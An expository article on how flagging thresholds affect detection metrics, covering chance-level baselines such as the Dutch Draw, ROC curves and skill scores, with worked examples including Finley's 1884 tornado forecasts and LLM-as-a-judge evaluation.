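# Chance-Level Baselines and Threshold Changes in Detection Metrics

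## How a threshold turns a score into hits, misses and false alarms

A detector gives each case a number, called the score, and flags the case if its score is above the flagging threshold, written τ. Spam filters, tornado warnings, blood tests for disease and the classifiers that AI companies use to catch harmful text in language model output all work this way. Whoever runs the detector usually chooses τ and can change it without changing anything else about the detector. Changing τ also changes most of the figures that describe how well the detector works.

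Meteorologists have worked on this problem since the 1880s, when the American sergeant John Finley published the results of his twice-daily tornado forecasts and critics attacked how he scored them. Forecast verification, the branch of meteorology that grades forecasts, uses the terms "hit" and "false alarm", which also apply to any detector.

### One detector at two thresholds

An imaginary detector scores 1,000 cases between 0 and 1. The event is present in 100 of them, and someone has checked all 1,000, so each flag can be judged right or wrong. A hit is an event the detector flags, and a miss is an event it does not. A false alarm is a flag on a case without the event. The remaining cases, with no event and no flag, are correct negatives. Here are the counts at a low threshold (τ = 0.3) and a high one (τ = 0.7).

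| | Event present | Event absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.3, flagged | 90 hits | 180 false alarms | 270 |
| τ = 0.3, not flagged | 10 misses | 720 correct negatives | 730 |
| τ = 0.7, flagged | 42 hits | 18 false alarms | 60 |
| τ = 0.7, not flagged | 58 misses | 882 correct negatives | 940 |
| All cases, at either τ | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Machine-learning writers call this two-by-two table a confusion matrix, and its cells true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. In *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write all four cells as functions of the flagging threshold, τ. They point out that the share of cases with the event does not depend on τ, so the bottom row of the table applies to both settings. They also distinguish τ from the event threshold, which determines which real outcomes count as the event,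 such as more than 10 mm of rain. The event threshold does not change in this example.

All the usual metrics are ratios of these counts.

| Metric | Definition | τ = 0.3 | τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, s | events / all cases | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Flag rate, q | flags / all cases | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Hit rate, H | hits / events | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| False-alarm rate, F | false alarms / non-events | 0.20 | 0.02 |
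| Precision | hits / flags | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy | (hits + correct negatives) / all cases | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| F1 | 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Critical success index | hits / (hits + misses + false alarms) | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The hit rate is also called recall, sensitivity or the true-positive rate. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate. Neither F1 nor the critical success index includes correct negatives, which matters when the event is rare and nearly all cases are correct negatives. The critical success index equals F1 / (2 − F1), so the two metrics always rank any two tables the same way.

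The false-alarm rate and the false-alarm *ratio* are easily confused. The rate divides false alarms by the non-events, while the ratio divides them by the flags and so equals one minus precision. *Forecast verification*, a reference website that meteorologists maintain, abbreviates the ratio to FAR, but Pic and colleagues use FAR for the rate. The two can differ greatly. Stephenson (2000), in *Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill*, reprints the results of Finley's 100 tornado forecasts, of which 28 were hits and 72 were false alarms. No tornado came on 2,752 occasions, so Finley's false-alarm rate was 72 / 2,752, or under 3%, while his false-alarm ratio was 72%.

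### How the rates constrain each other

Every flag falls either on an event or on a non-event. Events make up a share s of the cases, and the detector flags a share H of them. Non-events make up the remaining 1 − s, and the detector flags a share F of those. Adding the two gives the flag rate:

q = sH + (1 − s)F

At τ = 0.3 this comes to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.09 + 0.18 = 0.27, and at τ = 0.7 to 0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.042 + 0.018 = 0.06. Both agree with the table. At the low threshold, two thirds of the flags fall on non-events, although the detector flags only one non-event in five, because non-events outnumber events nine to one. Precision is the first term divided by the sum, sH / q, so it depends on the base rate even when H and F do not.

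Stephenson notes that three numbers fully describe the four counts in a two-by-two table once the total is given. He uses H, F and the bias, which is the number of flags divided by the number of events, or q / s. The bias is 2.7 at the low threshold here and 0.6 at the high one, compared with 1.96 for Finley. A given set of cases also fixes the base rate, which leaves two free numbers, and fixing the flag rate leaves only one. With 100 events and 60 flags, for example, if there are 42 hits, there must be 18 false alarms, 58 misses and 882 correct negatives.

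At a fixed base rate and flag rate, each additional hit means one fewer false alarm and one fewer miss, so every performance metric in the table improves. Two detectors tested on the same cases can therefore rank differently on different metrics, with one ahead on precision and the other on hit rate, only if they flag different numbers of cases.

### What happens as the threshold rises

Any case that scores above 0.7 also scores above 0.3, so raising τ can remove flags but not add any. The numbers of hits and false alarms therefore either fall or stay the same. H is hits divided by the 100 events, F is false alarms divided by the 900 non-events, and q is all flags divided by the 1,000 cases. Because these denominators don't change with τ, H, F and q can't rise either.

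Precision has no such guarantee, because its denominator is the number of flags. *Precision-Recall*, from the documentation of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that lowering a threshold that was too high may add only true events, which raises precision. Lowering one that was about right or already too low adds false alarms and reduces precision.

The old precision is a weighted average of the precision among the flags that remain after τ rises and the precision among those that drop out. Precision therefore rises exactly when the dropped flags contain a smaller share of true events than the old flags as a whole, and falls exactly when they contain a larger share. Raising τ from 0.3 to 0.7 drops 210 flags, of which 48 (23%) are hits. That share is below the old precision of 33%, so precision rises to 70%. If raising τ again to 0.95 leaves ten flags, five of them hits, then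 the 50 dropped flags include 37 hits (74%). That share is above 70%, so precision falls to 50%.

Similarly, accuracy rises when more than half of the dropped flags were false alarms. It gains 11 points as the threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.7, then falls back to 0.90 at a threshold of 0.95, the same score a detector that never flagged anything would get on these cases. F1 falls much further, from 0.53 to 0.09, because the detector now misses 95 out of 100 events.

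A forecaster judged only by hit rate can raise it by forecasting the event more often, while one judged only by the false-alarm ratio may be tempted to forecast the event too rarely. *Possible, Yes; Ignorant, Perhaps* (2026), which proposes a scorecard for forecasts stated in degrees of possibility, warns of both problems. It reports the hit rate and the false-alarm ratio alongside the critical success index, which balances them but varies with the base rate.

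### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how H and F change together by plotting the point (F, H) for every threshold τ. When τ is above every score, the detector flags nothing and the point is at (0, 0). As τ falls, the example detector's point moves through (0.006, 0.05), (0.02, 0.42) and (0.20, 0.90), then reaches (1, 1) when the detector flags every case. Either rate can stay the same as τ falls, but neither can decrease.

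Changing the threshold τ moves a detector's point along its curve of hit rate H against false-alarm rate F, but does not change the curve. A perfect detector's curve goes up the left side to (0, 1), where it catches all events with no false alarms, and then across the top. Flagging cases without regard to their contents gives, on average, a point on the diagonal H = F. If one detector's whole curve lies above another's, it separates events from non-events better at every setting. If the curves cross, the better detector depends on where the user wants to operate.

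Pic and colleagues describe how to reach the ROC points between two thresholds by choosing at random which threshold to apply to each case. An even split between 0.3 and 0.7 gives, on average, 66 hits and 99 false alarms, so H = 0.66 and F = 0.11, halfway along the straight line between the two ROC points. Precision does not average in this way. It is 66 / 165, or 0.40, well below the 0.52 halfway between the two thresholds' precisions of 0.33 and 0.70. A straight line between those two points on a precision-recall curve (precision plotted against hit rate) would therefore show results the detector cannot reach.

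The drop in precision at τ = 0.95 also appears as a dent near the origin of the ROC curve. Pic and colleagues explain that the curve has no dents essentially if and only if the probability of the event never falls as the score rises. In the example, the event occurs in 74% of cases scoring between 0.7 and 0.95, but in only half of those scoring above 0.95. Only ten cases score that high, so this might be luck. If the drop persisted in a larger sample, the scores would rank these two groups in the wrong order, and changing τ alone would not correct that.

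The ROC curve does not show the base rate. The point (0.02, 0.42) corresponds to a precision of 0.70 when 100 cases in 1,000 are events. If only ten were events, the same point would correspond to about four hits among 24 flags, a precision of 0.175.

### Grading a detector and grading with one

So far the detector has been under test, and a flag is right if it matches the label someone has given the case. A higher hit rate, precision, accuracy, F1 or critical success index counts as better, and so does a lower false-alarm rate. A higher or lower flag rate is not better in itself. Whether flagging 6% of cases is better than flagging 27% depends on which cases are flagged, although forecasters generally want the number of flags to match the number of events.

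People also use detectors to evaluate other systems. For example, they run a detector over a language model's outputs and report q, the share it flags, as a property of the model. A lower q is better if the flags mark harmful outputs, and a higher q is better if they mark correct answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies the case of correct answers, in which one language model judges another's responses and the evaluator reports the fraction it marks correct. Labels are scarce in this kind of work because the judge is there to save the cost of human labelling.

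Suppose the 1,000 cases are outputs of a language model and the 100 events are the harmful ones. The evaluator reports that 27% of outputs are harmful with τ at 0.3 and 6% with τ at 0.7, although the model has not changed and the true figure is 10% both times. Without labels, the evaluator sees the reported harm rate drop by more than three quarters but cannot see that the detector's hit rate has also fallen, from 0.90 to 0.42.

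The evaluator wants s but measures q, and the identity connects them. Solving it for the base rate gives

s = (q − F) / (H − F)

which is the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It recovers the right answer at both thresholds: (0.27 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) and (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.42 − 0.02) both equal 0.10. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out the same identity and the same correction for language-model judges. The formula needs H and F, though, and those need labels. Lee and colleagues get them from a small calibration set that humans and the judge both mark. For a judge with a hit rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3 that marks 30% of responses correct, they find that about 200 calibration examples, split evenly between correct and incorrect responses, bring the confidence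 interval under 0.1 in width. That is a modest amount of labelling, but according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) researchers routinely take raw judge scores as estimates of model quality, with neither a correction nor an interval.

The correction also fails when the detector flags nothing. Both terms of the identity are then zero, so either there are no events or the detector catches none of them, and the flag rate alone cannot show which. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports such a case for automated agents that handle transactions over several turns of conversation. The judge caught roughly a fifth of the failure patterns, and on one set of conversations it flagged nothing.

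## What a random flagger scores at each flag rate

A random flagger flags a share q of the cases without looking at them. Events and non-events are equally likely to be flagged, so on average it flags a share q of each, which gives H = F = q. A metric's chance level is a random flagger's average score, and this equation is enough to calculate it for the common metrics.

A random flagger's hits make up sq of all cases, its false alarms (1 − s)q, its misses s(1 − q) and its correct negatives (1 − s)(1 − q). Substituting these shares into a metric's formula gives the random flagger's score.

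- Precision is hits over flags, or sq / q, which leaves the base rate s.
- Accuracy is hits plus correct negatives, or sq + (1 − s)(1 − q).
- F1 is 2sq / (2sq + s(1 − q) + (1 − s)q). The denominator adds up to s + q, so F1 is 2sq / (s + q).
- The critical success index is sq / (s + q − sq).
- Specificity, the share of non-events that the detector leaves alone, is 1 − F, or 1 − q.
- Balanced accuracy, the average of hit rate and specificity, is (q + 1 − q) / 2, or 0.5.

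Here are the values when the event is present in 2% of cases.

| Metric | Chance level | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | q | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Specificity | 1 − q | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Precision | s | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Accuracy | sq + (1 − s)(1 − q) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 2sq / (s + q) | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| Critical success index | sq / (s + q − sq) | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
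| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Going from left to right has the same effect as raising the threshold of a detector whose scores are uninformative. Its accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.97 because nearly all cases are non-events and it flags fewer of them. Its hit rate drops from 0.50 to 0.01, and its F1 falls by about two thirds. Each percentage-point decrease in the flag rate raises accuracy by 1 − 2s percentage points, which is 0.96 here. If events made up more than half of the cases, chance accuracy would fall as the threshold rose.

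In the example with events in 10% of cases, the detector's accuracy and F1 both rose between τ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, but only F1 improved relative to chance. Accuracy rose by 11 points, to 0.92, while chance accuracy at the same flag rates rose by 17, from 0.68 to 0.85, so the detector's lead over chance shrank from about 13 points to 7. F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.53 while chance F1 fell from 0.15 to 0.075, so the detector's lead on F1 grew.

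Averaging a metric over classes can change how its chance level varies with the flag rate. Macro F1 is the mean of the ordinary F1 and a second F1 that treats the non-event as the positive class. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls a metric chance-corrected if no random classifier can exceed a bound that depends only on the number of classes. For a random flagger, macro recall, which for two classes is the same as balanced accuracy, always equals its bound of one half. Macro F1 has the same bound, but a random flagger reaches it only when its flag rate equals the base rate. With a base rate of s = 0.02, chance macro F1 is 0.35 at a flag rate of 0.5, 0.49 at 0.1 and 0.50 at 0.02. Raising the threshold over this range therefore raises chance macro F1 but lowers chance F1, so readers need to know which of the two an author means by "F1".

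Other metrics summarise all thresholds at once. The area under the ROC curve is 0.5 for random scores at any base rate. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each point where a falling threshold flags another event, and its chance level is about s, the base rate. *Match Cutting* (2022), a paper on finding pairs of film shots that cut together smoothly, therefore uses the base rate as its baseline. It supports this choice with a simulation that assigns random scores to 10,000 cases, repeated 1,000 times. Average precision is 0.20 when 20% of cases are positive and 0.80 when 80% are. The chance level is somewhat higher on a small test with rare events. With 20 events among 1,000 cases, the exact expectation is 0.026 instead of 0.020, because an event that lands near the top by luck raises the average more than one near the bottom lowers it.

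### The Dutch Draw

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, turn the random flagger into a standard baseline for any two-way classification task. Their procedure draws exactly n of the M cases at random, without replacement, and flags those. If E of the cases are events, the number of hits follows the hypergeometric distribution:

P(k hits) = C(E, k) × C(M − E, n − k) / C(M, n)

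Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formula divides the number of sets of n flags that contain exactly k events by the total number of sets of n flags. The average number of hits is nE / M, which is the flag rate times the number of events.

Once n is fixed, the number of hits determines the other three cells of the table. Most metrics are then linear functions of the hits, so substituting the average number of hits gives their expected values. The formulas above for precision, accuracy and F1 are therefore exact on a test set of any size. The critical success index is an exception because the hits also appear in its denominator. Van de Bijl and colleagues found no closed formula for its expected value, although a computer can add up the terms. The approximation sq / (s + q − sq) is usually close enough. With 1,000 cases, 20 events and 10 flags, it gives 0.0067,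 while the exact sum is 0.0069.

The Dutch Draw baseline is the best expected score over all flag rates. The table below gives it for the case where a higher score is better, with values for two public datasets. Bank Marketing records a bank's telephone campaigns and has 5,289 positive cases out of 45,211. Cleveland Heart Disease has 139 out of 303.

| Metric | Dutch Draw baseline | Flag rate that reaches it | Bank Marketing | Cleveland |
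|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 1 | flag everything | 1 | 1 |
| Specificity | 1 | flag nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Precision | s | any above zero | 0.117 | 0.459 |
| Accuracy | the larger of s and 1 − s | flag nothing if s is below one half | 0.883 | 0.541 |
| F1 | 2s / (1 + s) | flag everything | 0.209 | 0.629 |
| Critical success index | s | flag everything | 0.117 | 0.459 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | any | 0.5 | 0.5 |

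(The running text of *The Dutch Draw* gives 0.629 as the F1 baseline for Bank Marketing. Its table of results and the formula both give 0.209, and 0.629 belongs to the heart disease data.)

Flagging every case gives a perfect hit rate and flagging none gives perfect specificity, so neither metric alone can distinguish a good detector from a constant answer. An F1 of 0.6 would be a large improvement over chance on Bank Marketing but worse than flagging every patient on Cleveland. The best flag rate is usually at one extreme, but van de Bijl and colleagues give an exception for the geometric mean of hit rate and specificity. With nine events among ten cases, the best random policy is to flag three.

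Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) had already proved the result for F1 in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. The expected F1 of a detector with no information, 2sq / (s + q), always rises with the flag rate, so the detector maximises it by flagging everything, however rare the event. Lipton et al. also found this effect in practice when they trained a model to tag biomedical articles with terms from a list of 26,853 and set a separate threshold for each term to maximise the average F1 across terms. The model had no useful information for some rare terms, including "Platypus", and the procedure attached those terms to more than a third of all test documents.

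Pries, van de Bijl and colleagues (2023) prove in *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* that no way of guessing without looking at the cases can beat the Dutch Draw on average, if the cases come in random order and the metric ignores their order. The random order is needed because, with a fixed order, some list of flags would match the labels exactly, and submitting that list would get a perfect score without reading any cases.

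After shuffling, a fixed list of n flags has the same distribution of hits as n flags drawn at random. Tossing a coin for each case varies the number of flags, so it is a mixture of random draws of different sizes. Its average score can't be higher than the average score of the best size in the mixture.

### Which flag rate to compare against

A random baseline means little without a stated flag rate. *MoVa* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests how well language models recognise moral values in text and compares their F1 scores with a random baseline whose flag rate equals the base rate. When the two rates are equal (q = s), the formula 2sq / (s + q) reduces to s, so a base rate of 0.1923 gives a chance F1 of 0.1923.

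At the same base rate, flagging texts by a fair coin flip would give an F1 of 0.28, and flagging every text would give 0.32. Like the matched baseline, neither method uses the content of the text. The choice of baseline makes no difference to the strongest results in *MoVa*, such as F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.87 for two language models on short stories about liberty. It would matter for a score of 0.30, which is well above the matched baseline but below the score for flagging everything.

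When events are rare, flagging everything gets almost twice the F1 of the matched baseline, but both scores are so low that the difference seldom matters. Chen and colleagues also classify 2,436 ethnographic texts by seven types of cooperation, most of which appear in fewer than 5% of the texts. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the model's predicted probabilities, so the model flags about 5% of texts. For a type present in 1% of texts, a random flagger at that flag rate would have an F1 of 0.017, compared with 0.010 for the matched baseline and 0.020 for flagging everything.

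Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, make the same choice in a task with several classes, labeling patterns of biased thinking in messages people wrote to therapists. Their random baseline assigns each label as often as it occurs in the data, so the chance F1 of each class equals that class's share of cases. Weighted F1 averages the class scores in proportion to class size, so its chance level is the sum of the squared shares. For two classes with shares of 90% and 10%, that is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Always answering with the larger class scores slightly higher, at 0.85.

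The sum of squares depends heavily on the number of classes and how uneven they are. The scores that Sharma and colleagues report for one set of human labels imply a chance level of about 0.52 for deciding whether a message contains any distortion and about 0.17 for naming the main one. Their models score 0.77 and 0.38 on these tasks. Most of that 39-point gap comes from the difference in chance level, which is why Sharma and colleagues rescale the scores before comparing them, as a skill score does.

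The right flag rate for the random flagger depends on the evaluator's question. To test whether a detector places its flags better than chance, the evaluator should give the random flagger the same flag rate as the detector. To test whether the detector at its present threshold beats the best policy that ignores the cases, the evaluator should compare it with the Dutch Draw baseline. A flag rate equal to the base rate represents a guesser who knows how common the event is. This is a reasonable convention, but it is easier to beat on F1 than flagging everything.

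### How often luck gives a good score

Chance levels are averages, and a single test can land well away from them. Take 1,000 cases with 20 events and a detector that flags 10. A random flagger averages 0.2 hits, for a precision of 2%, but no actual test can produce 0.2 hits. The probability of no hits at all is

(980/1000) × (979/999) × … × (971/991) = 0.816

because each flag in turn has to miss all 20 events. That leaves a probability of 18% that a random flagger gets at least one hit, and one hit among ten flags is a precision of 10%. An evaluator who reports "precision five times the base rate" on this test has found something that pure luck produces almost one time in five.

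A random flagger gets two or more hits 1.6% of the time, and three or more less than 0.1% of the time. This calculation is the one-sided Fisher exact test. It holds the numbers of flags and events fixed and calculates how often random placement would get at least as many hits as the detector did.

The same precision is much stronger evidence on a larger test. With 10,000 cases, 200 events and 100 flags, the base rate and flag rate are unchanged, but a precision of 10% now means ten hits, where a random flagger would average two. A random flagger would get at least ten hits less than once in 10,000 tries. The example detector at τ = 0.95 also clearly beats chance, even with only ten flags. Five of them are hits at a base rate of 10%, and a random flagger would do that well less than 0.2% of the time.

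Raising the threshold makes this problem worse. On the test with 1,000 cases and 20 events, a random flagger's precision averages 2% at every flag rate, but its standard deviation grows from 0.4 points with 500 flags to 1.3 points with 100 flags and 4.4 points with 10, more than twice the average. With 10 flags, most random flaggers have a precision of zero, and a minority have a precision of at least 10%, which looks impressive.

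### The best of many thresholds

So far we have assumed that the threshold was fixed before anyone looked at the results. In practice, people often try many thresholds on labelled data and report the best score. A fair comparison gives the random flagger the same choice of thresholds, which raises its score.

Suppose a detector scores ten cases, one of which is an event, and the scores are pure noise. The event is then equally likely to land at any rank from 1 to 10. If it lands at rank r, the threshold with the best F1 flags the top r cases, which gives one hit and r − 1 false alarms, for an F1 of 2 / (1 + r). This is 1 if the event comes first, 0.67 if it comes second and 0.18 if it comes last. The average over the ten ranks is 0.40, more than twice the 0.18 from flagging every case.

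| Metric | Chance level, best threshold fixed in advance | Chance level, best threshold found on the test data |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Precision | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.91 |

The search hardly changes accuracy, because flagging nothing already scores 0.90 and the search improves on that only in the one case out of ten where the event comes first.

Lipton and colleagues call this a winner's curse and argue that F1 is especially prone to it. If the threshold is high enough to flag only the top case, that case is a hit with probability s, the base rate, and a single hit may give a better F1 than flagging everything. With 1,000 cases and 20 events, the single hit gives an F1 of 0.095, while flagging everything gives 0.039. According to their analysis, a larger test doesn't make this less likely until the number of cases passes (1 − s) / s², which is 2,450 at a base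 rate of 2% and nearly a million at a base rate of one in a thousand.

They also simulated the search, with 10,000 runs at each base rate and a million cases in each run. The scores were random, so flagging everything always maximized expected F1. When events were common, the search chose thresholds that flagged nearly everything. But as the base rate fell, it switched to thresholds that flagged almost nothing.

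A search also helps a random flagger less when the attempts overlap more. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases with 20 events, ten random flags reach a precision of 10% with probability 18%. If the evaluator tries five thresholds, which flag the top 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 cases of one random ranking, the probability that at least one reaches 10% is only about 20%, because each set of flags contains all the smaller ones. If the evaluator instead tries five unrelated random detectors with ten flags each, the probability is 1 − 0.816⁵, or 64%. Switching models or rewriting a prompt therefore raises the chance of a lucky result more than moving a threshold does, at least for this metric and these thresholds.

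*Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) deals with attempts of this more independent kind. In-context learning means giving a language model its task through instructions and examples in the prompt, and researchers commonly try several prompts on the same data. The paper proposes comparing the best accuracy with the expected maximum accuracy of as many random classifiers as there were attempts. In a random sample of 20 conference papers from 2023, six reported using several prompts. Three of them disclosed that they reported the best result, and only one gave the number of times it had used the validation data, which a reader needs to work out the right chance level.

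The paper proposes a baseline for accuracy and leaves F1 to future work. For other metrics, an evaluator can shuffle the labels, rerun the whole search on the shuffled data, record the best score, and repeat a few hundred times. The average of those best scores is the chance level of the search. Alternatively, the evaluator can choose the threshold on one set of labelled cases and score it once on another. The ordinary chance level then applies, but fewer labelled cases are left for scoring.

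### Is chance too weak an opponent?

Comparing a detector with a random flagger may reveal little, since any serious detector should beat one. Van de Bijl and colleagues agree that a simple dummy classifier can be too easy to beat, so they take the best one for each metric. They call this baseline "a minimal requirement" for a new method. A detector that beats it should still be compared with the best existing detector for the task.

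Van de Bijl and colleagues trained five standard algorithms on the Cleveland data with scikit-learn's default settings. A decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier both scored below the baseline on the F-score and the critical success index, so flagging every patient would have scored better. An ordinary model can therefore fall below chance without anyone noticing. The test set was a tenth of the 303 patients, so a few different predictions could have changed the outcome, and the result is weak evidence against those two algorithms.

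*Worse than Random* (2026) has firmer evidence from a related problem, feature selection, where a method decides which measurements in a dataset to keep. The baseline keeps a random subset, and over many repeated draws its result varies little on most datasets. Judged by how well the selected measurements supported classification, one established method, Variance Score, fell below this baseline on all seven image datasets. Two other methods did so on most of the seven, mostly by more than five standard deviations, which is too much to plausibly be noise.

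The opposite complaint is that the Dutch Draw is unfairly strong. It picks the ideal flag rate for each metric separately, whereas a detector has one threshold, which its designer may have chosen with another metric in mind. Van de Bijl and colleagues reply that the baseline isn't meant to be the best method, and that a model built for accuracy should still beat it on F1. In their later paper, Pries and colleagues say only that a model should always beat the baseline on a metric if its designers optimised it for that metric.

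The narrower demand seems right. At τ = 0.95 the example detector has an F1 of 0.09, half the 0.18 that flagging everything would get, so it fails the Dutch Draw. But half of its flags are correct at a base rate of 10%, and its F1 is five times the 0.018 that a random flagger gets with the same ten flags. The detector has plenty of information about which cases are events, but its threshold is far too high for a good F1. A detector with worthless scores also fails the Dutch Draw, so that test alone can't distinguish a bad threshold from worthless scores. Comparing the detector with a random flagger at its own flag rate does distinguish them.

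## Skill scores and the ceiling that the flag rate sets

A skill score puts the comparison with a random flagger into a single number. It takes a measure of performance, subtracts what some reference forecast would have scored, and divides by the gain a perfect forecast would have made over the same reference:

skill = (score − reference score) / (perfect score − reference score)

A perfect forecast gets a skill score of 1, a forecast no better than the reference gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number. According to *Forecast verification*, the usual references in meteorology are random chance, persistence (forecasting that present conditions will continue) and climatology (the long-term average). A forecast that looks good against one reference can look bad against another, as Finley's critics showed in 1884.

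### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May 1884, Finley, of the US Army Signal Corps, made two forecasts a day for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, most of them covering eight hours. In each forecast he stated whether conditions favoured tornadoes, and he scored it as a yes or no (Murphy, 1996, *The Finley Affair*).

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
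| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803). Two months later, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out in the same journal that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time (2,752 of 2,803). Finley made 95 errors, while never forecasting a tornado would have resulted in 51, so the formula gives his skill relative to that baseline as (95 − 51) / (0 − 51) = −0.86.

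Few people would conclude that Finley's forecasts were worse than useless. Accuracy treats a false alarm and a missed tornado as equally bad, and all 51 of the silent forecaster's errors are missed tornadoes. If a miss is instead R times as bad as a false alarm, the weighted error total is 23R + 72 for Finley, 51R for the silent forecaster, and 2,752 for a forecaster who always warns. Finley does better than the silent forecaster when R is above 72/28, or about 2.6, and better than constant warning when R is below 2,680/23, or about 117. His forecasts were worth having when R is between those limits, but accuracy sets R at 1, which is below the lower limit.

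### Three corrections for chance

Gilbert's remedy was to compare Finley with a random flagger who issues the same number of warnings. A hundred warnings placed at random would hit 100 × 51 / 2,803 = 1.82 tornadoes on average. Finley hit 28, which is 26.18 more than chance. Because the numbers of warnings and tornadoes are fixed, Finley's correct negatives also exceed chance by 26.18.

The excess as a share of all cases is s(H − q), where s is the base rate, H is the hit rate and q is the flag rate. Three well-known skill scores divide this excess by different quantities.

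The **Heidke score** is accuracy corrected for chance. Accuracy gains the excess twice, once in hits and once in correct negatives, and a perfect forecast would gain one minus the chance accuracy, which simplifies to s + q − 2sq. So

Heidke = 2s(H − q) / (s + q − 2sq)

Finley made 2,708 correct forecasts out of 2,803, and chance would give 2,655.64, so his skill score is (2,708 − 2,655.64) / (2,803 − 2,655.64) = 0.36. Statisticians call this score Cohen's kappa. Heidke published it in 1926, but Murphy traces it to the mathematician M. H. Doolittle, who derived it in 1888. Doolittle objected to averaging two such different kinds of forecast at all, and wrote that taking chance out of the average "merely renders their worthlessness less apparent".

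The **Gilbert score** corrects the critical success index, which ignores correct negatives. Gilbert subtracted the random hits from the top and the bottom of the fraction:

Gilbert = (hits − random hits) / (hits + misses + false alarms − random hits)

This gives 26.18 / 121.18 = 0.22, slightly below the uncorrected 28 / 123 = 0.23. Putting the critical success index through the general formula gives 0.218 instead of 0.216, because a random flagger would have more misses and false alarms than Finley, and Gilbert's version keeps Finley's counts. When Gilbert swapped the labels, so that "no tornado" became the event, the uncorrected index jumped from 0.23 to 0.97, while the corrected one stayed at 0.22. Meteorologists now often call the corrected index the equitable threat score. It equals Heidke / (2 − Heidke), so it and the Heidke score always rank detectors the same way, just as F1 and the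 critical success index do.

The **Peirce score** is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, H − F. It follows from the general formula when the measure is balanced accuracy, which is 0.5 for every random flagger and 1 for a perfect one. The formula then doubles the gain over 0.5, which gives H − F. Finley's score is 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.52.

The logician C. S. Peirce derived the same score by a different argument. He supposed that an infallible forecaster makes a share i of the forecasts and that someone guessing at random makes the rest. If the guesser warns a share g of the time, the hit rate is i + (1 − i)g and the false-alarm rate is (1 − i)g, so the difference between them is i. Finley's table is what one would expect if the infallible forecaster made 52% of the forecasts and the guesser made the other 48%, warning about one time in eighteen. Later authors rediscovered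 the score at least twice, and it is also called the true skill statistic and the Hanssen–Kuipers discriminant.

The table below compares the scores for Finley's forecasts, for those of a forecaster who never warns, and for those of a hypothetical forecaster with the same hits as Finley but twice as many false alarms.

| Score | Finley | Never warning | Finley with 144 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
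| Accuracy | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.940 |
| Heidke | 0.36 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Gilbert | 0.22 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Peirce | 0.52 | 0 | 0.50 |

All three skill scores rate Finley's forecasts above never forecasting a tornado, but they differ in how much they penalize false alarms. Doubling the false alarms lowers the Heidke score by more than a third but the Peirce score by only a twentieth, because the Peirce score divides false alarms by the 2,752 non-events. When events are rare, this fraction is close to zero and the Peirce score tends towards the hit rate alone, as CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a worked example on an Australian weather research site, points out.

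A skill score can also hide which system is more accurate. Silence is more accurate than Finley's forecasts but has a lower Heidke score, because the correction compares the two with different chance levels, 98.2% for silence and 94.7% for Finley. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (2019) similarly argues that, for probability forecasts, the original scores allow a useful comparison of two systems and converting them to skill scores destroys it. Any skill score should at least be reported with the uncorrected figures and the flag rate.

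### The skill ceiling

Chance correction gives a random flagger an expected score of about 0 at every flag rate, but not every detector can reach 1. A detector can't have more hits than flags or events, so its flag rate limits how far above chance it can score.

The limit is easiest to see for Peirce. The flag rate q is a weighted average of H and F, with weights s and 1 − s, so H − q = (1 − s)(H − F) and therefore

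Peirce = (H − q) / (1 − s)

With the flag rate q and the base rate s fixed, only the hit rate H can vary. If the detector flags fewer cases than there are events, its Peirce score is highest when every flag falls on an event. Its hit rate is then q/s, its false-alarm rate is 0, and its Peirce score is q/s. If the detector flags more cases than there are events, its score is highest when it catches every event and only the remaining flags are false alarms. Its hit rate is then 1, and its Peirce score is (1 − q) / (1 − s). The score can reach 1 only when the flag rate equals the base rate.

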